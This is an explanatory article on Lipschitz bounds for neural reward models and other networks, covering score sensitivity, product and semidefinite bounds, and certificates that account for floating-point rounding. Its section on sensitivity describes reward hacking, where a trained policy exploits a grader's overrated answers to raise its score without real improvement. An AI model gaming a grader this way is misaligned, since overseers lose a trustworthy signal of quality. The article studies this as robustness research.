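# Lipschitz bounds on the scores of neural reward models

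## Neural graders and the meaning of a Lipschitz constant

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer's quality. Developers of large language models use these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where they adjust the model that writes the answers, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. A reward model is one kind of grader, the general term for a function that scores outputs for training or selection. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, so for a grader it limits how far a small change in the input can move the score. For many architectures, one can calculate an upper bound on this constant from the network's weight matrices alone.

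Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down the condition in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. It entered neural network research through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but which the network gets wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early explanation of these errors, for which researchers treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much each could amplify a small change, and found the bounds to be very large.

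### Training on pairs of answers

Most developers build a reward model from an existing language model. The language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes new vectors, called hidden states, from the previous layer's vectors. A final linear layer, the reward head, computes the score from the last hidden state at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe and notes that it discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, both in training and in use.

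The training data contain no scores. People, or an AI model in their place, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. To get from such choices to a number, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write x for a complete input (prompt and answer), r(x) for its score, x_c for the input with the chosen answer and x_r for the input with the rejected one. The model then sets

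P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x_c) − r(x_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the data set:

loss = −log σ(r(x_c) − r(x_r)).

With natural logarithms, the loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss step by step from the Bradley–Terry probability and notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss.

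Training leaves more than a single constant undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better, and a single score does not measure quality on its own. This also affects sensitivity, because the training data do not determine part of the score difference between inputs with different prompts. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are more reliable.

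### Why sensitivity matters

Once the reward model exists, developers put it to work on the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual objective as

average score of the policy's answers − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets how heavily this change is penalized. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

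Both methods favour answers that the grader overrates. An error on one input in a million does little harm when inputs arrive by chance, but training moves the policy towards whatever has scored well, and an overrated answer has scored well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploiting the grader thereby becomes part of the training objective. It gives this as the reason why reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure, is so common. The policy needs no intent for this, since ordinary gradient descent can do the searching. If slight changes to an answer can move its score a long way, that search may find large undeserved gains close to quite ordinary answers, and so the sensitivity of the grader is worth knowing. (FAR.AI itself places more hope in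 training methods that tolerate a vulnerable grader than in making graders robust.)

### The Lipschitz inequality

A grader r is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in the score, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the inequality always holds. If the constant is 4, the scores of two inputs at distance 0.1 can differ by at most 0.4. Unlike a test on a sample, the inequality covers every pair of inputs, including those no one has tried.

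Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state that the Lipschitz constant of a smooth function under Euclidean distance equals the greatest length of its gradient, which is the function's slope at its steepest point. This holds on a convex set of inputs, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The inequality presupposes a distance, and text has no obvious one. The usual way round this is to measure distance between embeddings, a choice with consequences of its own. Even among vectors the value of L depends on how one measures. Take a linear score on 4,096 coordinates in which every coordinate has weight 1/64:

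| Distance between two inputs | Lipschitz constant of the same score |
|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the difference | 1 |
| Largest change in any one coordinate | 64 |
| Sum of the changes in all coordinates | 1/64 |

The function is the same in each row. Under the second distance, an input can move by 1 in all 4,096 coordinates at once and still count as having moved by 1, so the score can change far more. A Lipschitz constant is therefore incomplete without a stated distance. The constant also depends on the units. Multiplying all the input vectors by ten and adjusting the network to return the same scores reduces the constant to a tenth of its value.

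### Constants, bounds and estimates

The exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is rarely available. Computing it is NP-hard, as Luo and colleagues note, so no known method stays practical in general as networks grow. People usually report some other number instead, and the conclusions one can draw depend on which number they report.

The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. Luo and colleagues found that earlier literature had incorrectly given the constant as 1, which is still a valid upper bound because a slope that never exceeds 1/4 also never exceeds 1. A Lipschitz bound is any number proven to be at least as large as the constant. Any inequality that holds with the constant also holds with the bound, though it may be looser. The bound that takes the least computation for a whole network is the product of its layers' bounds, which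 for linear layers are the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector).

Measuring how a function changes at or between particular inputs gives a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Between 0 and 2 the sigmoid rises from 0.50 to 0.88, a slope of 0.19, so its constant is at least 0.19. For a grader, one can divide the difference in score between any two inputs by the distance between them, or take the length of the gradient at a single input. An optimiser can then search for inputs that give a larger value, but however long it runs, the function may be steeper elsewhere. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) takes the largest ratio in a sample as an empirical estimate of the Lipschitz constant of reward functions for images. This estimate is only a lower bound, because the sample may have missed a more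 sensitive region.

Some methods extrapolate beyond the sample. CLEVER, which Luo and colleagues describe in their survey, collects gradient lengths near an input, fits an extreme value distribution to them and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be good, but it carries no formal guarantee because it may be above or below the true value.

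The constants described so far are global, meaning they cover the whole input space. A local Lipschitz constant restricts both inputs to a stated region, such as a ball around one answer. It can never exceed the global constant and is often much smaller. For inputs of 4 and above, the local constant of the sigmoid is about 0.018, a fourteenth of its global value. Some functions have only local constants. For example, t² gets steeper without limit, so no single L works for all t, but between −1 and 1 the constant is 2. A local constant doesn't bound the effect of a change that leaves the region.

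### The scale of the scores

If a reward model has a Lipschitz constant of 500, dividing all its scores by 500 gives a model with a constant of 1. A smaller constant therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model is more stable.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that every classifier built from standard feed-forward layers has some finite Lipschitz constant L. Dividing its outputs by L gives a network with constant at most 1 that makes the same decisions and is exactly as easy to fool. The same applies to a grader r whose constant L is finite and positive. The rescaled grader r/L is 1-Lipschitz, but it ranks every pair of answers as r does, makes the same best-of-N selection, and is exactly as reliable.

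The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scale of the scores, though adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. For a pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a lead of 1, the loss is 0.31; multiplying all scores by ten reduces it to below 0.0001. Training can therefore keep scaling up the scores, and L with them, without changing any ranking. Béthune and colleagues show that in a loss of this form, a multiplier on the scores, called the temperature, is interchangeable with the Lipschitz constant. A large L may thus mean little more than that the developers trained the reward model for a long time or at a high temperature.

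In reinforcement learning the scale has practical effects as well. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the policy that maximises the objective above in closed form: the probability of an answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / λ),

where π_ref is the initial policy. Replacing r by r/L has the same effect as multiplying λ by L. With L above 1 the best policy then stays closer to where it started, and the developer who wants the old policy back has to divide λ by L. Speed suffers too if nothing else is adjusted. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. Rescaling a grader is harmless for ranking, then, but a policy trained on the rescaled scores with the old settings will come out different.

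The remedy is to judge L against the gap m between the scores of two answers. Dividing all scores by 500 divides both m and L by 500, so m/L stays the same. This ratio is a distance in input space, the minimum an input must move for its score to change by m.

### How large a change can reverse a ranking

Let answer a lead answer b by m, so that r(a) − r(b) = m > 0, and let L be positive. Now change a into a′ and leave b alone. By the Lipschitz inequality the score of a falls by at most L‖a − a′‖, hence

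r(a′) − r(b) ≥ m − L‖a − a′‖.

The right side is positive as long as ‖a − a′‖ is less than m/L, so no change smaller than m/L can reverse the order. The same argument applies if b changes and a stays fixed, since the score of b can rise by at most L times the size of the change.

When both inputs change, the effects can add up, because a's score may fall while b's rises. The order is safe if the two distances sum to less than m/L, which holds whenever each is below m/(2L). Both inputs often move together, because both contain the prompt, which may be reworded. Likewise, in best-of-N, if the top answer leads the runner-up by m and each of the N inputs moves by less than m/(2L), the top answer stays on top. These bounds cannot be improved from L and m alone. If the score rises along a straight line with slope L, moving a down and b up by m/(2L) each makes their scores equal.

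A similar formula in the literature on image classifiers has an additional factor in the denominator, which is √2 for Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues give its general form. The factor arises because a classifier computes several class scores from the same input, whereas a reward model computes only one score.

A guarantee of this kind concerns stability. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate for a wrong prediction only shows that the prediction stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. This is awkward for graders because m/L grows with m. The more a grader overrates a bad answer against a good one, the larger the change must be before their order could reverse.

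In practice, analysts have to use another number in place of L. Suppose answer a scores 2 points higher than answer b and the true constant is 4, so changing one answer by less than 0.5 cannot reverse their order. An analyst who has only an upper bound of 400 will certify changes below 0.005, which is correct but a hundred times stricter than necessary. An analyst who has searched for steep places and found a slope of 2 might set the limit at 1, which is wrong because a change of 0.6 could reverse the order. Only the upper bound supports a guarantee, and the guarantee is less useful the further the bound lies above the true constant.

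## Computing a bound from the weight matrices

In a feed-forward network, each layer passes its output only to the next, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds is a valid bound for the whole network. Computing this product bound requires only the weight matrices, with no data or search over inputs.

### From single layers to the network

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is a vector of constants called the bias. The bias cancels when one compares two inputs:

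(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′).

The distance between the outputs therefore depends on W and not on b. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v. Some v reaches this maximum, so the spectral norm is exactly the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer. It equals the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. W turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. A reward head has only one row of weights, so its spectral norm is the Euclidean length of that row.

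An activation function follows most linear layers and usually acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common choice, returns max(0, t). It never increases the distance between two numbers and preserves it when both are positive, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Luo and colleagues give constants of 1 for tanh and softplus, about 1.1 for swish and about 1.13 for GELU. These constants multiply across layers, so 48 GELU layers contribute a factor of about 350 to the bound.

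Constants multiply when one layer follows another. If the first layer has constant L₁ and the second has L₂, two inputs at distance d leave the first layer at most L₁d apart and the second at most L₂L₁d apart. For a network with k linear layers and ReLU between them, this gives

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W_k‖₂ · … · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂.

When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most the sum of the branches' constants, reached in the worst case when both outputs change in the same direction. The most common example is a residual block, which returns x + φ(x). If φ has constant L, the block has constant at most 1 + L. For 24 blocks in sequence with L = 1, multiplying the blocks' bounds gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

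Luo and colleagues prove a general version of the bound for any pattern of forward connections, which multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and sums the products. They describe a block-by-block calculation as tighter, but for a plain chain of residual blocks the two give the same number. With two blocks, for example, expanding (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) gives one term for each of the four paths. The block-by-block calculation takes far less computation.

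The attention layers of transformers don't fit this scheme, because they multiply parts of the input by one another, and they need separate treatment.

### A small grader worked in full

Consider a grader with two inputs:

r(x) = 0.5·ReLU(3x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂).

Its first weight matrix multiplies x₁ by 3 and leaves x₂ unchanged, so it stretches any vector by a factor of at most 3. ReLU contributes a factor of 1. The output weights, 0.5 and 2, have Euclidean length √(0.25 + 4) ≈ 2.06. The product bound is therefore 3 × 1 × 2.06 ≈ 6.18.

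If the scores of two answers differ by 1, a Lipschitz bound of 6.18 guarantees that their order stays the same when one answer changes by less than 1/6.18 ≈ 0.16, or when both change by less than about 0.08 each. This guarantee is conservative, because the true Lipschitz constant is 2.5.

### Other ways of measuring distance

The same procedure works for other distances, with a different matrix norm in place of the spectral norm. If the distance between two inputs is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate (the maximum norm), the matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the matrix norm is the largest column sum of absolute weights. Both are simple to calculate directly from the weights, whereas the spectral norm generally takes an iterative calculation.

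| Distance between inputs | First layer | Output layer | Product bound | Change certified for a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 3 | 2.06 | 6.18 | 0.162 |
| Largest change in a coordinate | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.133 |
| Sum of the changes | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.167 |

The certified changes in the last column are not directly comparable because they use different norms. A change of 0.13 in both coordinates has Euclidean length 0.18, so only the maximum-norm certificate covers it. A change of 0.15 in a single coordinate is covered only by the Euclidean certificate.

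A Euclidean certificate also implies one for the maximum norm. If each of n coordinates changes by at most ε/√n, the total change has Euclidean length at most ε. The guaranteed radius per coordinate therefore shrinks as inputs get longer. With 3,072 coordinates, a Euclidean radius of 0.141 guarantees only 0.0025 per coordinate.

### Finding the spectral norm

The usual method for large matrices is power iteration. It starts from a random vector v of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies v by W, multiplies the result by Wᵀ, and rescales to length 1. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v turns toward the direction with the largest one. After each round, the length of Wv is the estimate of the norm.

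Every such estimate is a lower bound on the spectral norm, because the matrix can't stretch a vector of length 1 beyond that norm. For the first matrix of the small grader, starting at exactly (0, 1) gives an estimate of 1 after any number of rounds, although the norm is 3. A random start almost never has this problem, but stopping after finitely many rounds still leaves the estimate slightly low, and these errors compound across layers. If the estimates for 100 layers are each 1% too low, their product is only about 37% of the correct one. A bound computed this way may be a good approximation, but it isn't strictly a proven bound.

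Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a method called Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value, so the largest pulls further ahead of the rest. After k such steps, the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm is still an upper bound on the original spectral norm, and a much closer one. For the matrix with entries 3 and 1 on its diagonal, with power iteration starting halfway between the two axes, the results are:

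| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

In Murray's test networks, simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, which inflated the products by a factor of between ten thousand and ten billion.

### Convolutions and the layer norms of AlexNet

Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) across the image. A convolution is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix whose rows reuse the same few weights. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels, 3 input channels and 16 output channels has only 432 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image its matrix has about 50 million entries. Power iteration avoids building this matrix because it only needs to apply the convolution and its transpose.

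A convolution's spectral norm can exceed the Euclidean norm of its kernel, so the kernel's norm is not a valid bound. For example, suppose a convolution replaces each pixel in a row with the sum of its left neighbour, twice its own value and its right neighbour. The kernel (1, 2, 1) has a Euclidean norm of about 2.45, but the convolution turns a row of ones into a row of fours, except at the edges. If the row wraps around at the ends, the convolution's spectral norm is 4.

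In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy et al. (2013) used the Fourier transform to compute the norms of convolutional layers. A convolution with wrap-around edges acts on each spatial frequency of the image separately, so its large matrix splits into small matrices, one per frequency, that mix the channels. The layer's norm is the largest of the small matrices' norms.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" applies the calculation to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The convolutional layers had norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of the eight norms is about 790,000, so the bound allows a change of length 0.001 in the image to move the output by up to about 790.

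Even this figure omits some factors. AlexNet also has contrast-normalisation layers, whose constants depend on their settings. Szegedy and colleagues assign a constant of 1 to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. This is correct when the windows don't overlap, but AlexNet's do, so one changed value can be the maximum in several windows. A strict bound therefore needs an extra factor for each pooling layer.

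In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for AlexNet, and they considered the norms consistent with this. They noted that instability could arise as early as the first layer. A small enough upper bound rules out adversarial examples, they explained, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist. The norms also didn't explain why the same altered images fooled networks with other architectures or training data. They suggested penalising the layer norms during training, an idea that later methods such as spectral normalisation use. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) computed constants layer by layer for AlexNet and for GoogleNet, a deeper network.

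### The EfficientNet challenge

People have publicly disputed whether such a calculation counts as a proof about a real network. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 online chat, an Anthropic employee with a background in software verification argued that theorem-proving would not make advanced AI safe. To support this, the employee offered $1,000 for solving what was meant to be a far easier problem.

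The challenge was to prove how much an image classifier's probability for some digit can change when the lowest bit of one pixel changes, which is the smallest change an image file can record. The classifier had to be from the EfficientNet family and trained to at least 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The proof was due before 2023 and could not involve running the network or an equivalent calculation. The challenger also offered to bet that nobody would manage it by 2025, or prove anything comparable about a model of GPT-3's class by 2040.

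Another commenter replied that the weight matrices already give an upper bound, since image models are Lipschitz and one can ignore the ReLUs. EfficientNet uses swish instead, but this changes the calculation only by a factor of 1.1 per activation. The challenger agreed to pay for a checkable proof about the actual architecture but insisted that it cover floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits. The other commenter thought that rounding hardly mattered, especially if a somewhat looser bound was acceptable. The challenger disagreed, noting that rounding, underflow and overflow cause trouble in training and occasionally in use. The challenger later offered half the prize for any non-trivial bound.

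The size of the bound is also an obstacle. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing the lowest bit changes a pixel by 1/255. The softmax function, which turns the network's class scores into probabilities, has Lipschitz constant 1/2, according to Luo and colleagues. A Lipschitz bound L on the class scores then limits the change in probability to L/510. This limit is trivial unless L is below 510, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. AlexNet's product of 790,000 is far above this threshold, so an ordinarily trained EfficientNet would probably need a much tighter method, or training that keeps its norms small.

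A user named Maxwell proposed a way round both problems. The first layer would multiply every pixel by 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number in the 32-bit format, and the next operation would scale the result back up. Pixels below one half would round to 0 in the multiplication, and pixels above one half would round to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which the scaling would turn into 1. The rest of the network would therefore receive only black and white pixels. The boundary lies between grey levels 127 and 128, whose binary forms differ in all eight bits, so changing the lowest bit of any pixel would never cross it and would leave the probability exactly unchanged.

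The construction also shows why the floating-point condition matters. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel and leave every pixel unchanged, so their Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the output jumps from 0 to 1 between two grey levels 1/255 apart, a slope of 255. A bound computed from the weights alone would therefore be wrong for the network when it runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

The challenger considered Maxwell's assumptions fair and promised to pay if the method worked, but objected that it had little in common with a useful safety proof. Maxwell had checked the rounding step in NumPy, a numerical library, and intended to write the full code. Maxwell's public comments contain no later report on the code and no indication that anyone claimed the prize. The trick would also depend on the software, because some systems replace numbers as small as 2⁻¹⁴⁹ with zero, and the network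 would then receive a blank image. According to Murray, TensorFlow's 32-bit mode does this.

### Certificates that hold under rounding

Murray tested whether ordinary Lipschitz certificates still hold when the network rounds its calculations. The tests used an earlier certifier with a machine-checked correctness proof, which calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. Its bounds are not always loose enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. For each of three image classifiers, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs for which the certificate was false.

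These failures occurred at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. A search among ordinary images found no false certificate at the distances people normally certify (0.3 for MNIST). So the commenter was right that rounding hardly matters in practice for naturally trained networks of this size.

Tampering with the weights can produce false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and a compensating bias to the output. Biases have no effect on a Lipschitz bound, so the certificates barely changed. But the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the biases cancel. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and 9,549 of 10,000 images received certificates. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance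 that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

A larger Lipschitz bound would not repair this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the bound for exact arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Carried over to a grader in which one answer changes by at most ε, the condition becomes

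m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m is the computed score gap, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the original answer's score, and E₂ bounds the rounding error in the score of every answer within distance ε of it. In the small grader, with a gap of 1 and a total rounding allowance of 0.01, the certified distance falls only from 0.162 to 0.160. If the allowance exceeds the gap, the condition certifies nothing. The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

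Some correct certificates are lost as well. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray could certify in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to reduce the allowance.

| Test set | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
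| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its input vectors are very long compared with the changes to certify, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters.

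Other verifiers also account for rounding, but they usually need more computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, which replaces each coefficient in its calculation with an interval and always rounds outwards. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. In Murray's comparison, GPUPoly's 32-bit version certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Murray's method takes a few milliseconds per input after a one-off computation of the norms. For the CIFAR-10 network, that computation took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. Murray checked the theorems with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates has no machine-checked proof.

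Arithmetic precision is a serious limitation for large reward models. Developers often run language models in 16-bit formats, and Murray's method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic. The program rejects any layer whose input width times the relative rounding error is 1 or more. In the standard 16-bit format, that happens at 2,048 coordinates, half the width of a 4,096-coordinate hidden state. Many chips reduce the error by adding up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, but Murray leaves that case to future work. The theory also doesn't yet cover rounding in smooth activations, batch normalisation or residual connections. EfficientNet has all three, so the method does not settle the 2021 challenge. Transformer graders have residual connections throughout, so the theory doesn't yet cover them either.

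## Why the bounds are loose and how they can be tightened

The grader from the previous section, r(x) = 0.5·ReLU(3x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂), has a product bound of 6.18 and a true Lipschitz constant of 2.5. With only two neurons, one can find the true constant by listing every gradient. Each ReLU is either off, with slope 0, or on, with slope 1, which leaves four cases:

| x₁ | x₂ | Gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
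| negative | negative | (0, 0) | 0 |
| positive | negative | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| negative | positive | (0, 2) | 2 |
| positive | positive | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 |

The score is steepest where both inputs are positive, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the gradient there. When two answers' scores differ by 1, the true constant guarantees that changing one answer by less than 0.4 won't reverse their ranking, while the product bound guarantees this only for changes smaller than 0.16.

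The difference arises because the two layers are most sensitive in different directions. The first layer stretches most along x₁, by a factor of 3, but the output layer gives the neuron behind x₁ a weight of only 0.5. The product bound multiplies the largest stretch of the first layer (3) by the largest stretch of the second (2.06), although no change to the input is stretched by both factors. A change of length 1 in x₁ alone moves the score by at most 1.5. A change of the same length in the most effective direction, 0.6 in x₁ and 0.8 in x₂, moves it by 2.5.

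In a deeper network this can happen at every junction between layers, and the lost factors multiply. The small grader loses a factor of about 2.5 at its only junction. Ten junctions with the same loss would make the bound about 8,600 times too large. Random weights behave similarly. If ten large square matrices with independent Gaussian entries are each scaled to a spectral norm of about 2, the product of their norms is about 1,024, but the norm of their product is only about 5.3.

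### Dead neurons, biases and ill-conditioned weights

*Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the looseness of the product bound to dead neurons, biases and ill-conditioned weight matrices.

A dead neuron is one whose output never changes. Kuang and colleagues give an example with two neurons in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

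Since the first ReLU's output y is never negative, the input to the second ReLU is never positive, and its output z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is one million. Other neurons stay off for all the training data but could switch on for unusual inputs. A global bound has to include the steep slope of such a neuron because some input does activate it. Including that slope makes the bound loose only if such inputs never matter.

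Biases cause slack because the product bound doesn't use them, although they determine where each neuron switches on. A construction by Kuang and colleagues, here with 100 neurons, makes this clear:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + … + ReLU(x + b₁₀₀).

Both weight vectors have length 10, so the product bound is 100 for any choice of biases. If the biases are 1, 2, 3, ..., the neurons switch on one at a time as x rises, and the slope alternates between 1 and 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the 50 subtracted neurons all switch on at x = −1, before any of the others, which makes the slope −50. The two networks have the same weights, so any valid bound that uses only the weights must be at least 50 for both.

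In a network with sine activations, biases can make neurons cancel. The function sin(x) + sin(x + π) is 0 for every x, yet its product bound is √2 × √2 = 2. With both biases set to zero, the function becomes 2 sin(x), and the bound of 2 is exact.

The product bound is loose when one layer undoes the uneven stretching of another. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 1,000 and leaves x₂ unchanged, and the second divides the first coordinate by 1,000. Together they return the input unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 1,000. For linear networks that compute the identity, Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound is exact only if every weight matrix has a condition number (the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one) of 1. Each layer then stretches all directions equally, so the next layer has no uneven stretching to undo.

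All the slack in the small grader is of this kind. Because ReLU(3t) = 3·ReLU(t), one can move the factor of 3 into the output layer without changing the function:

r(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂).

Written as 1.5·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂), the network has a first layer of norm 1 and an output layer of norm 2.5, and the product bound is exact. Moving a factor of 3,000 from the output weight on x₁ into the first layer gives 0.0005·ReLU(3000x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂), which is the same function but has a product bound of about 6,000. Kuang and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any ReLU network to make its product bound arbitrarily large. A very large bound may therefore come from how the network distributes its weights between layers and have little to do with the function it computes. Rescaling neurons is a first step towards a tighter bound that takes little computation, but in wide layers it rarely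 makes all the singular values equal, and it doesn't address biases or dead neurons.

### The difficulty of exact computation

Listing the gradient for every on/off pattern, as in the table of four gradients, is impractical for realistic networks. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The list would also have to exclude patterns that no input produces. In the example with y and z, no input turns both neurons on, and including that pattern would give a constant of one million.

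Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) cites a proof by Jordan and Dimakis that no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the constant in general. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Both results concern the worst case, so the exact constant may still be computable for small networks. According to Kuang and colleagues, exact algorithms exist only for piecewise linear activations such as ReLU.

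### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced a tighter global bound called LipSDP in 2019. It needs the weight matrices and limits on the slope of the activation function, but no data. For ReLU the slope lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by d, its output therefore changes by some e between 0 and d, so that

e(d − e) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only the weaker fact that e is no larger than d in absolute value.

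In the small grader, changing the input by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the inputs of the two neurons by d₁ = 3δ₁ and d₂ = δ₂, and changes the score by 0.5e₁ + 2e₂. To prove that L is a Lipschitz bound, it is enough to find multipliers t₁ and t₂, neither of them negative, for which

L²(δ₁² + δ₂²) − (0.5e₁ + 2e₂)² − 2t₁e₁(d₁ − e₁) − 2t₂e₂(d₂ − e₂) ≥ 0

for all values of δ₁, δ₂, e₁ and e₂. For actual neurons, e₁(d₁ − e₁) and e₂(d₂ − e₂) are never negative, so the squared change in the score can be at most L² times the squared change in the input. The inequality holds for L = 2.5 with t₁ = 25/36 and t₂ = 25/4. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant of the small grader.

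For larger networks, a computer searches for the multipliers and the smallest L. An expression of this form is never negative if a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on L² and the multipliers, so minimising L² under this condition is a semidefinite program, for which standard solvers exist.

LipSDP takes a lot of computation because its matrix has a row for every input coordinate and every hidden neuron. Ten layers of 4,096 neurons give about 41,000 rows and 1.7 billion entries, and a general solver's running time typically grows at least with the cube of the number of rows. A faster variant uses one multiplier for each layer instead of one for each neuron. On the small grader it gives a bound of about 3.98, because a single multiplier can't compensate for the different scales of the two neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP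 on random networks and on small classifiers for MNIST and for Iris, a set of 150 flower measurements. Kuang and colleagues cite bounds between 50 and 500 from their MNIST experiments. To show how loose the product bound can be, they cite figures from earlier papers that range from about 100 to more than 10²⁰, the largest from the LipSDP paper.

Even with unlimited computing time, LipSDP would not generally give the exact constant. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that its matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary for a bound to hold. LipSDP also ignores biases, so it can't return less than 50 for the 100-neuron network whose true constant is 1. The original paper also allowed multipliers that link pairs of neurons, which seemed to give tighter bounds, but other researchers later found counterexamples to that version, so its bounds do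 not count as proven. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using one multiplier per neuron, as in the calculation above.

### Bounds for the neighbourhood of one input

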